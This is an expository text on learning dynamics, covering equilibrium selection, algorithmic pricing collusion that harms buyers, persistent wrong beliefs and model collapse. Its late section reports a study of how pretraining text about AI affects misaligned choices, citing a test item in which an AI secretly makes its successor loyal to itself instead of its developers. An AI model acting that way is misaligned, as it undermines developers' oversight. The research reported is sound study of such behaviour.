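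In games with a potential, one can calculate the long-run distribution directly. When an agent switches actions, the potential changes by as much as that agent's payoff, so the probability of moving from one state to a neighbouring state, divided by the probability of moving back, is exp(β × change in potential). Moves in the two directions therefore balance when each state's probability is proportional to exp(β × potential), which gives the long-run distribution. As β grows, nearly all the probability is on the states with the highest potential. With payoffs averaged over partners, the potential is 20 when all ten offices use format 1 and 30 when all use format 2. At the error rates above, all ten offices would use format 2 about 100,000 times as often as all ten would use format 1.

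Blume finds that symmetric noise, whatever its exact form, selects the risk-dominant convention in every two-strategy coordination game with a large enough population. Noise is symmetric if a given payoff advantage produces the same odds of choosing the better strategy, whichever strategy that is. Every asymmetric rule in the class Blume studies selects the other convention in at least one game. Asymmetry could arise if people tried one format more readily because it was new, or avoided it because of its name.

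These results assume that payoffs change linearly with the number of people using each strategy. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) shows that without this assumption, symmetric rules can select different equilibria. In a large population, the difficulty of leaving a convention is the sum of the unlikelihoods of the mistakes along the way. Under uniform mistakes, each mistake has an unlikelihood of 1, whatever its payoff disadvantage d. The unlikelihood is d under the logit rule and d²/4 under the probit rule, where normally distributed errors disturb people's view of their payoffs.

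Suppose format 1 is ahead by 3 whenever fewer than 40 per cent use format 2, and format 2 is ahead by 1 whenever more do. The resistance to leaving format 1 is then 0.4 under uniform mistakes, 1.2 under logit and 0.9 under probit. The resistance to leaving format 2 is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.15 respectively. Uniform mistakes therefore select format 2, while the other two rules select format 1. Sandholm proves that every rule in this family selects the same strategy only if, for every margin, that strategy is ahead by at least that margin over a larger range of population shares than its rival is. This condition is stricter than risk dominance.

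The replies to Bergin and Lipman therefore restore a definite prediction for many games. In the file-format game, the restored prediction is that everyone will end up with the worse format.

### Exploring less when payoffs are high

Agents may instead explore less when they are doing well. Suppose an office errs with probability ε⁸ in the basin of format 1, where everyone can earn 8, and ε⁶ in the basin of format 2, where everyone can earn 6. The ratio of the exponents, 4/3, is below the threshold. Ten offices leave format 1 with a probability of order ε³² and format 2 with a probability of order ε⁴², so learning still selects the worse convention. Payoff-dependent exploration favours the better convention only if exploration falls steeply enough as payoffs rise, or if a convention can collapse without many agents exploring at once.

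Several learning rules have the second property, and Wang and Wu (2026) cite two in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*. Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young (2012) designed a rule for agents who see only their own payoffs. In most games with equilibria in which nobody randomises, it selects whichever of those equilibria has the highest total payoff. Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao (2014) designed a rule that selects the combination of actions with the highest total payoff, such as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if that combination isn't an equilibrium.

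In the rule of Marden, Young and Pao, an agent is either content or discontented. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, while a discontented one tries actions at random and becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that all discontented agents become content together is the product of these terms, so the exponents add. Agents therefore settle most easily on the combination with the highest total payoff, which for the offices is format 1.

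Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, studies agents that compare their rewards with what they are used to earning. Each agent keeps a probability for every action and raises it after using the action, by an amount that depends on the reward. It also keeps an aspiration level, a slowly moving average of its past rewards, and reinforces an action less when the latest reward falls below that level. For example, an office used to earning 5 might give a reward of 6 its full weight of 6, while an office used to earning 8 might give it a weight of only 4. With small step sizes and little noise in the rewards, these agents spend nearly all their time at pure equilibria in any game that has positive payoffs and in which agents can always reach an equilibrium by improving one at a time. Selecting the efficient equilibria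 requires further conditions.

Experience may also reduce exploration. Bergin and Lipman report another result of Blume's in which the mistake rate in a state falls quickly with the number of times the population has been there. States the population happens to visit early then become hard to leave, whether good or bad, much as a lender with long records is slow to change.

### Testing beliefs and drawing new ones

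Wang and Wu give a general account of which equilibrium such exploration selects. Their players may face changing conditions, care about future payoffs and see one another's actions only imperfectly. The players learn in long epochs.

1. Each player keeps its policy fixed for an epoch and records what it can observe of the others' actions.
2. At the end of the epoch, it tests with a fixed probability whether its beliefs about the others fit this record.
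3. If the test rejects the beliefs, the player draws new ones at random from a finite set. If they pass, the player still draws new ones with probability ξ^f(V). Here V is the discounted payoff that the player expects under its beliefs, f is a positive increasing function and ξ is a number below 1. A player that expects more therefore explores less.
4. The player adopts a slightly noisy best reply to its beliefs.

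When all players' beliefs fit the others' behaviour, the policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. As ξ shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time at the equilibria that maximize the lowest f(V) among the players.

The proof uses the trees from mistake counting, but they become very simple here. To leave an equilibrium, it is enough for one player to draw new beliefs that change its policy so much that everyone's beliefs now fail the test. All players may then draw new beliefs together and land at any other equilibrium. The cost of leaving an equilibrium z is therefore m(z), the lowest f(V) there, whatever the destination. A tree leading to z contains one departure from every other equilibrium, so its total cost is

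(sum of m over all equilibria) − m(z).

The equilibria with the highest m(z) have the lowest total. These are the equilibria whose least satisfied player is least likely to disrupt them.

If f(V) is 8 for every office on format 1 and 6 on format 2, this rule selects format 1, although the same exploration rates did not lead to format 1 when four or seven offices had to err together. The rule also differs from rules that maximise total payoff. If one equilibrium gives two players 10 and 1 and another gives both 4, Wang and Wu's rule selects the second, even though the first has the higher total.

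When players have different functions f, a player can benefit from exploring more. Suppose one equilibrium gives two players 2 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 2. If f(V) is V for both players, the lowest value is 1 in each equilibrium and the rule favours neither. If f(V) is V/2 for the first player, the lowest values are 1 and 0.5, so the rule selects the equilibrium that the first player prefers. Van Damme and Weibull find the opposite in a game with the same two equilibria when only the second population makes mistakes, at a constant rate. Two thirds of a sample of its recent choices must be mistakes to upset the first population's favourite equilibrium, but only one third to upset the second population's favourite. The second population's random mistakes therefore help the first, whereas exploration helps the player who does it if that player explores most when its payoff is low.

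The theorem requires tests so accurate that they err less often than all players explore at once. If each of ten offices explored in 1 per cent of epochs, a test would have to err less than once in 10²⁰ runs. Wang and Wu describe a test that can reach any required accuracy, but only if the epochs are long enough, and nobody may change policy during an epoch.

### When the learners are competing firms

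The equilibrium that is best for the learners can be bad for everyone else. Wang and Wu apply their theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Suppose two firms have no costs, produce in whole units and face a price of 12 minus their total output. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, for a total of 36, the most they can earn together.

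One firm could then raise its output to 4 and earn 20 once, a gain of 2. But if both firms respond to any such deviation by producing 4 for two rounds, the deviator loses 2 in each of those rounds. Patient firms that remember the last two rounds can therefore sustain the high price. Producing 4 forever is also an equilibrium, so whether the outcome is competitive or collusive depends on the firms' beliefs about each other.

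Wang and Wu measure collusion by an index based on the profit of the firm that earns least. In this example, the index is 0 when that profit is 16 and 1 when it is 18. They prove that if firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe output accurately enough, then for some learning parameters every stochastically stable outcome has an index above 0. If the firms are identical and equal outputs maximise their joint profit, the index can be as close to 1 as desired. Collusion arises without any instruction to maximise joint profit, because each firm explores less when it expects to earn more, which makes competitive outcomes less durable.

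A longer memory never reduces the lowest profit that firms expect at the selected outcomes. A firm that remembers three rounds can ignore the oldest, so every equilibrium available with a two-round memory still exists. The lowest actual profit can still fall slightly, however, because the firms' beliefs are only approximately right.

When sales fall from 8 units at a price of 4 to 6 units at a price of 6, the buyers' surplus, which is the value of the goods to them minus what they pay, falls from 32 to 18. The buyers lose 14, while the two firms together gain 4. Buyers have no influence on which equilibrium is selected because they do not explore, and only players whose exploration can upset an outcome count towards the minimum.

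The theorem describes the very long run, which could take an enormous amount of time to reach. Suppose each firm can produce a whole number of units from 0 to 6, observes the other's output perfectly, and remembers two rounds. There are then 2,451 possible histories, counting the shorter ones at the start of play. A firm's beliefs specify what its rival will do after each history, so there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of beliefs, even if the firm assumes that its rival never randomises. The proof relies on all firms drawing suitable new beliefs at the same moment. The theorem requires only that the probability of this stays above zero as ξ shrinks, which it does, but if the draws are roughly uniform, it would not happen in any realistic amount of time. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method also needs coordinated epochs and restarts, and that each player must know how the game works.

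### Collusion in simulated pricing

Simulations show that much simpler algorithms can reach high prices in a feasible number of rounds. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing products. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices, so it faced 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept a running estimate of long-run profit. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, and these random picks became less frequent over time.

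Prices typically settled after hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. Profits were then about 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum, depending on how fast the algorithms learned and how much they explored. In the main setting, this figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. When the experimenters forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices.

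Calvano and colleagues (2021) later found collusion among Q-learners that could not observe their rivals' output, a setting closer to Wang and Wu's. Price wars among these learners followed chance falls in demand as well as real deviations.

These simulations do not test Wang and Wu's theorem, because exploration in them falls with time and does not depend on profit. Once exploration stops, the algorithms stay where they are, as a lender with shrinking gains does. The simulations therefore show where learners settle, while the theorem compares how long learners stay at each equilibrium when exploration never quite stops.

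High prices can also arise without the threat of punishment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, 2024) studied algorithms that gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of later price cuts could not restrain them. Algorithms that learned only from the price they had charged could still end up close to monopoly prices. When they also calculated what other prices would have earned in the same round, prices became competitive.

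A regulator could in principle use exploration to help buyers. Wang and Wu's proof assigns a positive number to each player at each equilibrium, and it doesn't use the assumption that this number rises with the player's own payoff. By the same argument, if firms explored less when the market price was lower, learning would select the equilibria with the lowest prices. Firms would have no reason to adopt this rule voluntarily, and a regulator could enforce it only if it could inspect their learning algorithms.

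## Wrong beliefs that the learner's own data never contradict

Exploration moves learners from one equilibrium to another. It also produces evidence that learners cannot get from random outcomes, no matter how many they collect.

Suppose a lender tries out a new district. It earns 1 on each loan that is repaid and loses 4 on each default, so lending pays if at least 80 per cent of borrowers repay. In fact 90 per cent do. The lender starts with a belief worth ten loans, nine of them repaid, and stops lending as soon as its estimate falls below 80 per cent. Two defaults at the start are enough, because they lower the estimate to 9/12. About 12 per cent of such lenders have enough bad luck to stop at some point. They never find out that they were wrong, because they see no more repayments once they stop lending.

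In 1974 Michael Rothschild showed that even a learner that values information can settle on a wrong belief. His seller chooses between two prices without knowing how well either sells, which is a bandit problem. Trying the price that looks worse costs money now, so after enough bad luck with one price, a seller that discounts future profits does best to abandon it for good, even if it is the better one.

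### Many lines through one point

A learner can hold a wrong belief forever even if it never stops acting. Suppose it chooses an effort x, the outcome is

y = 1 + x + noise,

and effort costs x²/2. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. A learner that knew all this would choose x = 1 and earn 1.5 on average.

Now suppose the learner believes that y = 1.25 + 0.5x. The best effort then appears to be 0.5, where it expects an average outcome of 1.5, which is also the true average. It earns 1.375 on average, as it expected, so an agent that explores only when its payoffs fall short of its expectations would not start exploring. After a million periods at this effort, it would know the average outcome at x = 0.5 to within about 0.001 but still know nothing about the slope, because every line through that point fits its data equally well.

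Many other wrong beliefs have the same property. A learner with slope estimate b chooses x = b, and its intercept estimate a fits the outcomes if a = 1 + b − b². For example, a learner that believes the slope is 1.5 and the intercept is 0.25 works too hard. It expects an outcome of 2.5 and gets 2.5, and it also earns 1.375.

Each of these beliefs, with the effort it leads to, is a self-confirming equilibrium. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993. A Nash equilibrium would also require the learner to be right about actions it never tries. The set of self-confirming equilibria depends on what players can observe, and Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set for players who distrust their own models. In the effort example, the learner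 could correct its belief by watching someone else make no effort. The average outcome would be 1 instead of 1.25, and the learner could draw the correct line through the two points.

### When none of the learner's models is right

The learner above could in principle discover the truth, because y = 1 + x is one of the lines it considers possible. Other learners, such as the government that kept escaping high inflation, have ruled out the truth from the start. Statisticians call their models misspecified.

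Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such learners. It consists of a pattern of actions and a belief that meet two conditions:

1. Every action the learner uses is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief puts weight only on the models that fit best, among those the learner considers, given how often it uses each action.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a model fits. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the model assigns, weighting each outcome by its true probability. If the noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared gap between the true and predicted averages. Berk–Nash equilibrium is named partly after Robert Berk, who proved in 1966 that Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models even when all of them are wrong.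 If the learner's models include the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium.

Overconfidence is a standard example. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe a worker whose output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by an unknown return. Suppose that ability and the return are both 1, so output at effort x is again 1 + x, but the worker is certain that their ability is 2.5. They then consider only lines of the form (2.5 + x)θ, where θ is the return, and none of these is the true line. At an effort of 0.5, output is 1.5, and the best fit is θ = 0.5, because (2.5 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 1.5. The worker therefore blames the low output on a poor return to effort. A return of 0.5 also makes 0.5 the best effort. The worker's line is 1.25 + 0.5x, the same wrong belief as before.

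A misspecified learner can also stay wrong while it keeps trying alternatives. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high one 20. The monopolist fits a straight demand line but considers only lines that are too flat to match both sales figures. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 once in 36 periods and believes that either price brings in 66.7. Its average revenue over all periods is also 66.7, as it expects. Its sales at the high price do contradict its belief, since it expects to sell 6.7 units and sells only 2, but none of the lines it considers fits the sales at both prices.

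### Why learning dries up

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that a Bayesian learner will usually fail to find the truth even when its models include it, so lasting error does not require misspecification. Their learner chooses an action x from an interval and sees y = α + βx plus normal noise. Its prior over α and β is normal, so it rules out no values of either. Its choice of x is a function of its current estimates, a and b, and their uncertainty.

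Let h(a, b) be the action the rule would prescribe if the estimates were certain. The theorem needs two conditions near certainty:

- *Smoothness*: small changes in the learner's beliefs change the action only slightly, and the rate of change has no sudden jumps.
- *Transversality*: ∂h/∂b ≠ h × ∂h/∂a.

Transversality means that the action responds to changes in belief that data at the current action cannot test. In the effort example, a learner at x = 0.5 could move from the line 1.25 + 0.5x to the line 1.2 + 0.6x. Both lines predict 1.5 at the current effort, but the second makes an effort of 0.6 look best. Here h = b, so the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.

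Where both conditions hold, the learner's slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability 1 for almost every true α and β, and the learner could work this out before it started.

The proof tracks the learner's slope precision V, which is 1 divided by the variance of its belief about the slope β. Let D be the gap between the learner's next action and the average of its past ones. With a long record, each period adds about D² to V, so an action equal to the past average adds nothing. The learner finds the truth only if V grows without limit.

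A learner with V = 4, an average past effort of 0.5 and an estimated slope of 0.6 chooses x = 0.6. The gap D between its effort and the past average is then 0.1, and V rises by only 0.01. An outcome one standard deviation above or below its prediction moves the slope estimate by about D/V, or 0.025, so the next gap is about 0.125 or 0.075. The average of these is still 0.1, but repeated percentage changes of this size shrink a typical gap, because a rise of 25 per cent followed by a fall of 25 per cent leaves it about 6 per cent smaller. With V near 4, a typical gap halves roughly every 20 periods. A smaller gap makes the data less informative, so the slope estimate moves less and the next gap stays small.

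Outcomes do pull the learner's estimates towards the truth, but much less than noise moves them. If the learner believes in the line 1.25 + 0.5x and tries 0.6, the outcome is on average 0.05 higher than the line predicts. This raises the slope estimate by 0.00125 on average, a twentieth of the typical random change. Halving the gap halves the random change but quarters the pull towards the truth. The gap shrinks more slowly as V grows, but Kaji and colleagues prove that enough evidence still does not build up.

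In the simulation, 2,000 advertisers started with the same prior, centred on the truth, and differed only in luck. After 5,000 periods, their estimates of the return to advertising had almost stopped changing. By then, 56 per cent overestimated their baseline sales and underestimated the return to advertising, and the other 44 per cent did the opposite.

### How wrong the learner stays

The theorem does not limit the size of the error. If V stops growing at 4, the slope estimate is typically off by 0.5, and the learner loses about 0.125 per period. If V stops at 400, the typical error is 0.05 and the loss is about 0.001 per period, so few people would call the equilibrium bad.

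A second theorem in the same paper shows that a learner who starts close enough to one of certain wrong beliefs, and is confident enough, stays nearby with probability as close to 1 as desired. The confidence required is a serious restriction, because a very confident learner's prior nearly excludes the truth. For example, an error of 0.5 is one standard deviation of the prior when V = 4 but five when V = 100.

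Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show that both theorems hold even for a learner that plans ahead and can experiment, choosing optimally and discounting the future at any fixed rate. Outside some knife-edge cases, any policy with a positive chance of learning the truth is therefore suboptimal for such a learner.

A rough calculation for the effort example shows why. Moving effort by d away from the level that looks best lowers the current payoff by d²/2. It also raises V by about d². The expected loss per period is 1/(2V), so this reduces the loss by about d²/(2V²) in every later period. If a payoff one period later counts δ times as much as one now, these later gains are together worth δ/(1 − δ) times that amount. The experiment is therefore worthwhile only while V² is below δ/(1 − δ).

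| Discount factor δ | Experiments stop paying at V of about | Expected loss per period then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.005 |

A patient learner stops experimenting only when it has little left to gain. The simulations of Kaji and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.6, at which a payoff ten periods away counts for less than 1 per cent of a payoff now. With a true slope of 1, learners whose estimates started at 0.5 ended at a median of 0.53, and those whose estimates started at 1.5 ended at a median of 1.36. These results illustrate the theorem for very impatient learners but are weak evidence about patient ones. The conclusion changes for a learner that cares only about its long-run average payoff. It can experiment enough to learn the truth without lowering that average, provided that the total payoff it gives up by experimenting grows more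 slowly than the number of periods.

### Learners that escape the theorem

Some rules violate transversality but still learn well. Suppose the learner wants only to keep the outcome at a target, so it picks the action at which its line predicts that target. A change of belief that doesn't change the prediction at that action doesn't change the action either. Kaji and colleagues show that such a learner can find the truth with probability close to 1 if its prior is concentrated near the truth. The learner keeps adjusting its action in response to errors in the predicted level, and these adjustments shrink slowly enough that the evidence about the slope grows without limit.

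Responding less to beliefs does not help in general. For example, a firm that always spends up to a fixed cap because it believes advertising pays very well gets no evidence about the slope. Kaji and colleagues also obtain the failure without optimisation, for a firm that spends a base amount plus a multiple of the estimated return, and without caution, for a central bank that ignores its own uncertainty.

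The other exceptions come from outside the decision rule. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, required experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the result. For example, a firm whose costs fluctuate will change its price for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about demand, and it may learn the slope without trying to. Kaji and colleagues' model is also linear and stable, with normal noise.

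### Which wrong beliefs survive a disturbance

The slope condition from earlier sections decides whether the overconfident worker's wrong belief is stable. If the worker acts on a return of θ, the return that best fits the resulting data is (1 + θ)/(2.5 + θ). This map has a slope of about 0.17 near 0.5, so deviations from 0.5 shrink quickly. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) uses the same test in a model where a society learns about productivity. Beliefs in that model converge to a stable equilibrium, and each stable equilibrium has a positive probability of being the limit.

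By contrast, when the correctly specified learner acts on any belief along the curve a = 1 + b − b², it has no reason to change its slope estimate. As with the response to a sunspot, the slope of the map along this curve is exactly 1, so nothing pulls the learner back to its old belief after a disturbance. It stays near the new belief only because it stops getting new evidence.

When there are finitely many actions, a belief can shift a little without changing what the learner does. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that this makes some wrong beliefs very durable. They call an equilibrium *uniformly strict* if its action is the only best choice under every best-fitting model. They prove that an equilibrium is uniformly strict exactly when the learner, however patient, settles on its action with high probability from every belief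 close enough to the best-fitting models.

Random outcomes do dislodge a learner from equilibria that fail a weaker version of this test. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they run either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the buyers accept. The first model predicts three eighths and the second five eighths, so they fit equally badly. A price of 5 is best only under the second model. Sooner or later, a chance run of refusals makes the seller confident in the first model, and it cuts its price. The price never settles, even though 5 is the only equilibrium.

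In another of their examples, noise determines whether the learner ends up at a good or a bad equilibrium. A seller produces 1 or 2 units, and a competitor sees this choice before also producing 1 or 2. The competitor produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produces 2. The price is 4.5 minus total output, so the seller earns 1.83 on average from producing 1 unit and 2.33 from producing 2. But the seller wrongly believes that the competitor moves without seeing its choice. If the seller produces 1 unit, it sees the competitor produce 2 units two thirds of the time. It expects the competitor to do the same if it switches to 2 units, so it calculates that switching would earn only 1.67. Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria, and from any prior that includes every belief the seller considers possible, the seller has a positive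 chance of ending at either.

Some stable equilibria can be reached only from certain starting beliefs. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe a central bank that would do better to peg its currency but fears that a peg would attract speculators. If the bank starts out pessimistic enough, it lets the currency float forever, because floating gives it no evidence about whether speculators would attack a peg.

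Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii found related conditions in 2020 for learners that consider a finite number of models. Roughly, a wrong model is stable if, when the learner nearly believes it, it fits the resulting data better than any rival does. These results all concern whether beliefs persist, and none of the conditions involves how well the learner does.

### What forced exploration costs

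One remedy is to make the learner vary its actions. In the effort example, suppose it adds d to the effort that looks best or subtracts d from it, with equal probability. Each period then adds about d² to the precision of its slope estimate. The deviations can shrink over time, but their squares must sum to infinity. Otherwise V levels off and some error remains.

The table covers 10,000 periods for a learner that starts with a slope estimate of 0.5 and V = 4. It includes only the evidence from the forced deviations. Losses are relative to a learner that knows the truth, and all figures are rounded.

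| d² in period t | Loss from deviations | Loss from slope error | Total | Typical slope error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1,250 | 13 | 1,263 | 0.02 |
| 0.7/√t | 69 | 66 | 135 | 0.08 |
| 0.7/t | 3 | 495 | 499 | 0.30 |
| 0.7/t² | 1 | 971 | 971 | 0.44 |

Deviating by 0.5 forever causes as much loss as the error it corrects. Fading like 1/t² is too fast, since the learner never gets far from its original belief. Fading like 1/t would eventually reveal the truth, but extremely slowly. The best schedule here balances the loss from deviating against the loss from holding a wrong belief. Its deviations shrink with the fourth root of time, from 0.84 in the first period to 0.08 in the last, and its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods.

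Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi proved in 2014 that a seller who must learn a linear demand curve cannot in general do better than this square-root growth. One of their rules achieves this rate by charging the price that looks best, but moving it away from the average past price if the two are too close. The minimum distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time. If the seller already knows average demand at one price, the loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. In the effort example, a learner that knew the intercept was 1 could work out the slope from outcomes at 0.5 alone.

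Exploration is worthwhile only if the learner has enough time to benefit from what it reveals. Over 50 periods, the best schedule in the table would lose about 7.3, while never exploring would lose 6.25. Over 100 periods, the schedule would lose slightly less than never exploring. A manager who expects to leave soon, or a firm that replaces its pricing system every few months, may have no reason to accept losses now for evidence that mainly benefits a successor.

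A learner with a constant gain has to keep deviating, and keep taking the resulting losses, because its old evidence loses weight. With a gain of 0.01, the constant deviation that minimizes the total loss is about 0.27, and that loss is about 0.07 per period. This is a little over half the loss from holding the wrong belief, and it does not shrink over time.

### Experiments read through the wrong model

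All these figures assume that the truth is among the learner's models. The overconfident worker gains almost nothing from the same experiments. If they vary their effort by 0.5 in both directions forever, the best-fitting return rises only from 0.5 to about 0.516. The experiments lower the worker's payoff by 0.125 per period and reduce the loss from the wrong belief by about 0.008. The worker has ample data showing that output rises one for one with effort, but they consider only lines that assume an ability of 2.5.

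The seller that misunderstands its competitor would have to try high output more than half the time to conclude that it is the right choice, because it pools each trial with all its other observations of how the competitor behaves. If it normally chooses low output and tries high output in 10 per cent of periods, it will still conclude that low output is better.

For the monopolist with two prices, exploration improves the decision but lowers revenue. If it is forced to charge 10 in a tenth of all periods, its best-fitting line becomes steeper, and it correctly prefers the low price whenever it has a choice. Yet its average revenue falls from 66.7 to 63.2 because the experiments are so costly. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, explain why such an improvement need not last. A misspecified learner's long-run beliefs depend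 on how often it has taken each action, so as the experiments become rarer, the best-fitting line shifts back. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) also proved that, for any given Berk–Nash equilibrium, short-sighted learners whose mistakes vanish over time can converge to it, so vanishing mistakes do not rule out any particular equilibrium.

Airlines have met this problem. They hold back some seats for late customers who will pay a high fare, and forecast how many there will be from past sales. But some people who would pay the high fare buy a cheap ticket if one is available. Selling cheap seats therefore reduces recorded high-fare sales, the forecast falls, and the airline holds back fewer seats on the next flight. William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt analysed this "spiral-down" effect in 2006. The forecasts can match the sales they produce while revenue keeps falling, because the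 forecasting model treats demand for expensive tickets as independent of the supply of cheap ones. Closing the cheap fare early on a few random flights would raise recorded high-fare sales on those flights, but the forecast would barely change if the model averaged all flights.

Keeping a separate average of the payoff from each action is simpler and would correct several of these errors. The seller would soon see that its profit averages 1.83 at one output and 2.33 at another. The monopolist would see averages of 68 and 20, and the airline could compare revenue on flights where it closed the cheap fare early with revenue on the others. This method needs no model of competitors or customers, but it becomes slow when there are many possible actions, because each needs its own trials. It also measures only how people respond to an occasional change. Travellers who have learned to expect cheap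 seats until the last week may react differently to one early closure than to early closures on every flight.

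## Feedback loops measured in trained and deployed systems

The lender, the ten offices and the overconfident worker are theoretical examples. To show that a real system behaves like them, a researcher would have to trace how one model's effect on the data shapes the next model, find at least two outcomes that persist, and observe chance events moving the system from one to the other. Studies of language models, hospitals, schools and police patrols have each done part of this.

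### Language models that read about AI

Language models learn partly from what people write about AI, so a widespread expectation that AI systems will misbehave might help cause it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion more of higher-quality text.

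The models differed only in what this text contained about AI. The baseline model was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text from which a blocklist had removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the web text. Others were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well.

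Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself instead of its developers. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 that came from textbooks. All the models then went through the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and to prefer better answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

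| Text about AI | Before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

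In the last column, the models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. "At the end" means during an extra final 1 per cent of training, which used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

The effect of good examples is large, carries over to the textbook questions and persists after post-training. The effect of bad examples is less consistent. They raised the score from 45 to 51 per cent, which is from slightly better than chance to about chance, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout was 13 points better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. When the same kind of text came at the end, the model remained 9 points worse than the baseline. In deployed models, the direction of the feedback may therefore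 depend on when the text enters training.

These are small models answering two-option questions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture. The synthetic documents also matched the test closely. Stories about kind AI companions, which look more like what people write unprompted, had a much smaller effect. Adding good examples lowered scores by 2 to 4 points on average across seven tests of general ability.

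The experiment covers half of a loop, the effect of training text on a model's behaviour. The other half would be the effect of deployed models' behaviour on what people write about them, which then enters the next training set. For this loop to have two stable outcomes, a ten-point rise in one model's misaligned behaviour would, over some range, have to raise the next model's by more than ten points. The results are not enough to calculate this, because the experiment didn't measure how behaviour changes the text. The results show that such a loop could exist, but not that it has more than one stable outcome.

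### Models trained on their own outputs

Researchers can close the loop completely by training a language model on text that an earlier model generated. Hardt points out that, with unlimited data, retraining makes the new model's predictions equal to the frequencies in its training text. If the old model generated all of that text, the new model is identical to the old one. Every model is then a fixed point, and the slope is exactly 1, as it was for learners who believed in sunspots, so nothing corrects an error.

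Real training sets are finite, and sampling error accumulates. A phrase that makes up one in a thousand sentences has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 sentences. If it is absent, a model that only copies frequencies never produces it again. When two phrasings compete, sampling eventually eliminates one of them, and each one's chance of surviving equals its initial share. Noise moves the system among infinitely many self-consistent models, but only towards those with less variety.

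In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained language models on Wikipedia text and then on one another's outputs. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations became repetitive. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues reported in 2023 that image generators also lose quality or variety unless each round of training includes enough fresh real images.

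Fresh outside data work as an anchor. Suppose a share α of each training set is human text and the rest comes from the previous model. Then

new model = (1 − α) × old model + α × human text,

where each term stands for a list of word frequencies. The gap between the model and human text shrinks by the factor 1 − α in every round, so the sensitivity falls from 1 to 1 − α and only one fixed point remains. With a tenth of human text, 22 rounds remove 90 per cent of the gap. The human text also brings back phrases that the model has lost. Hardt concludes that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when synthetic data are abundant.

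The lender's sensitivity is 1.23, so it needs a larger anchor. Adding records of borrowers whom its forecast could not affect would work like the penalty that pulled its forecasts towards a reference value. If those records made up more than 19 per cent of the data, they would guarantee a single fixed point. As with the reference value, that fixed point is good only if those records describe a good outcome.

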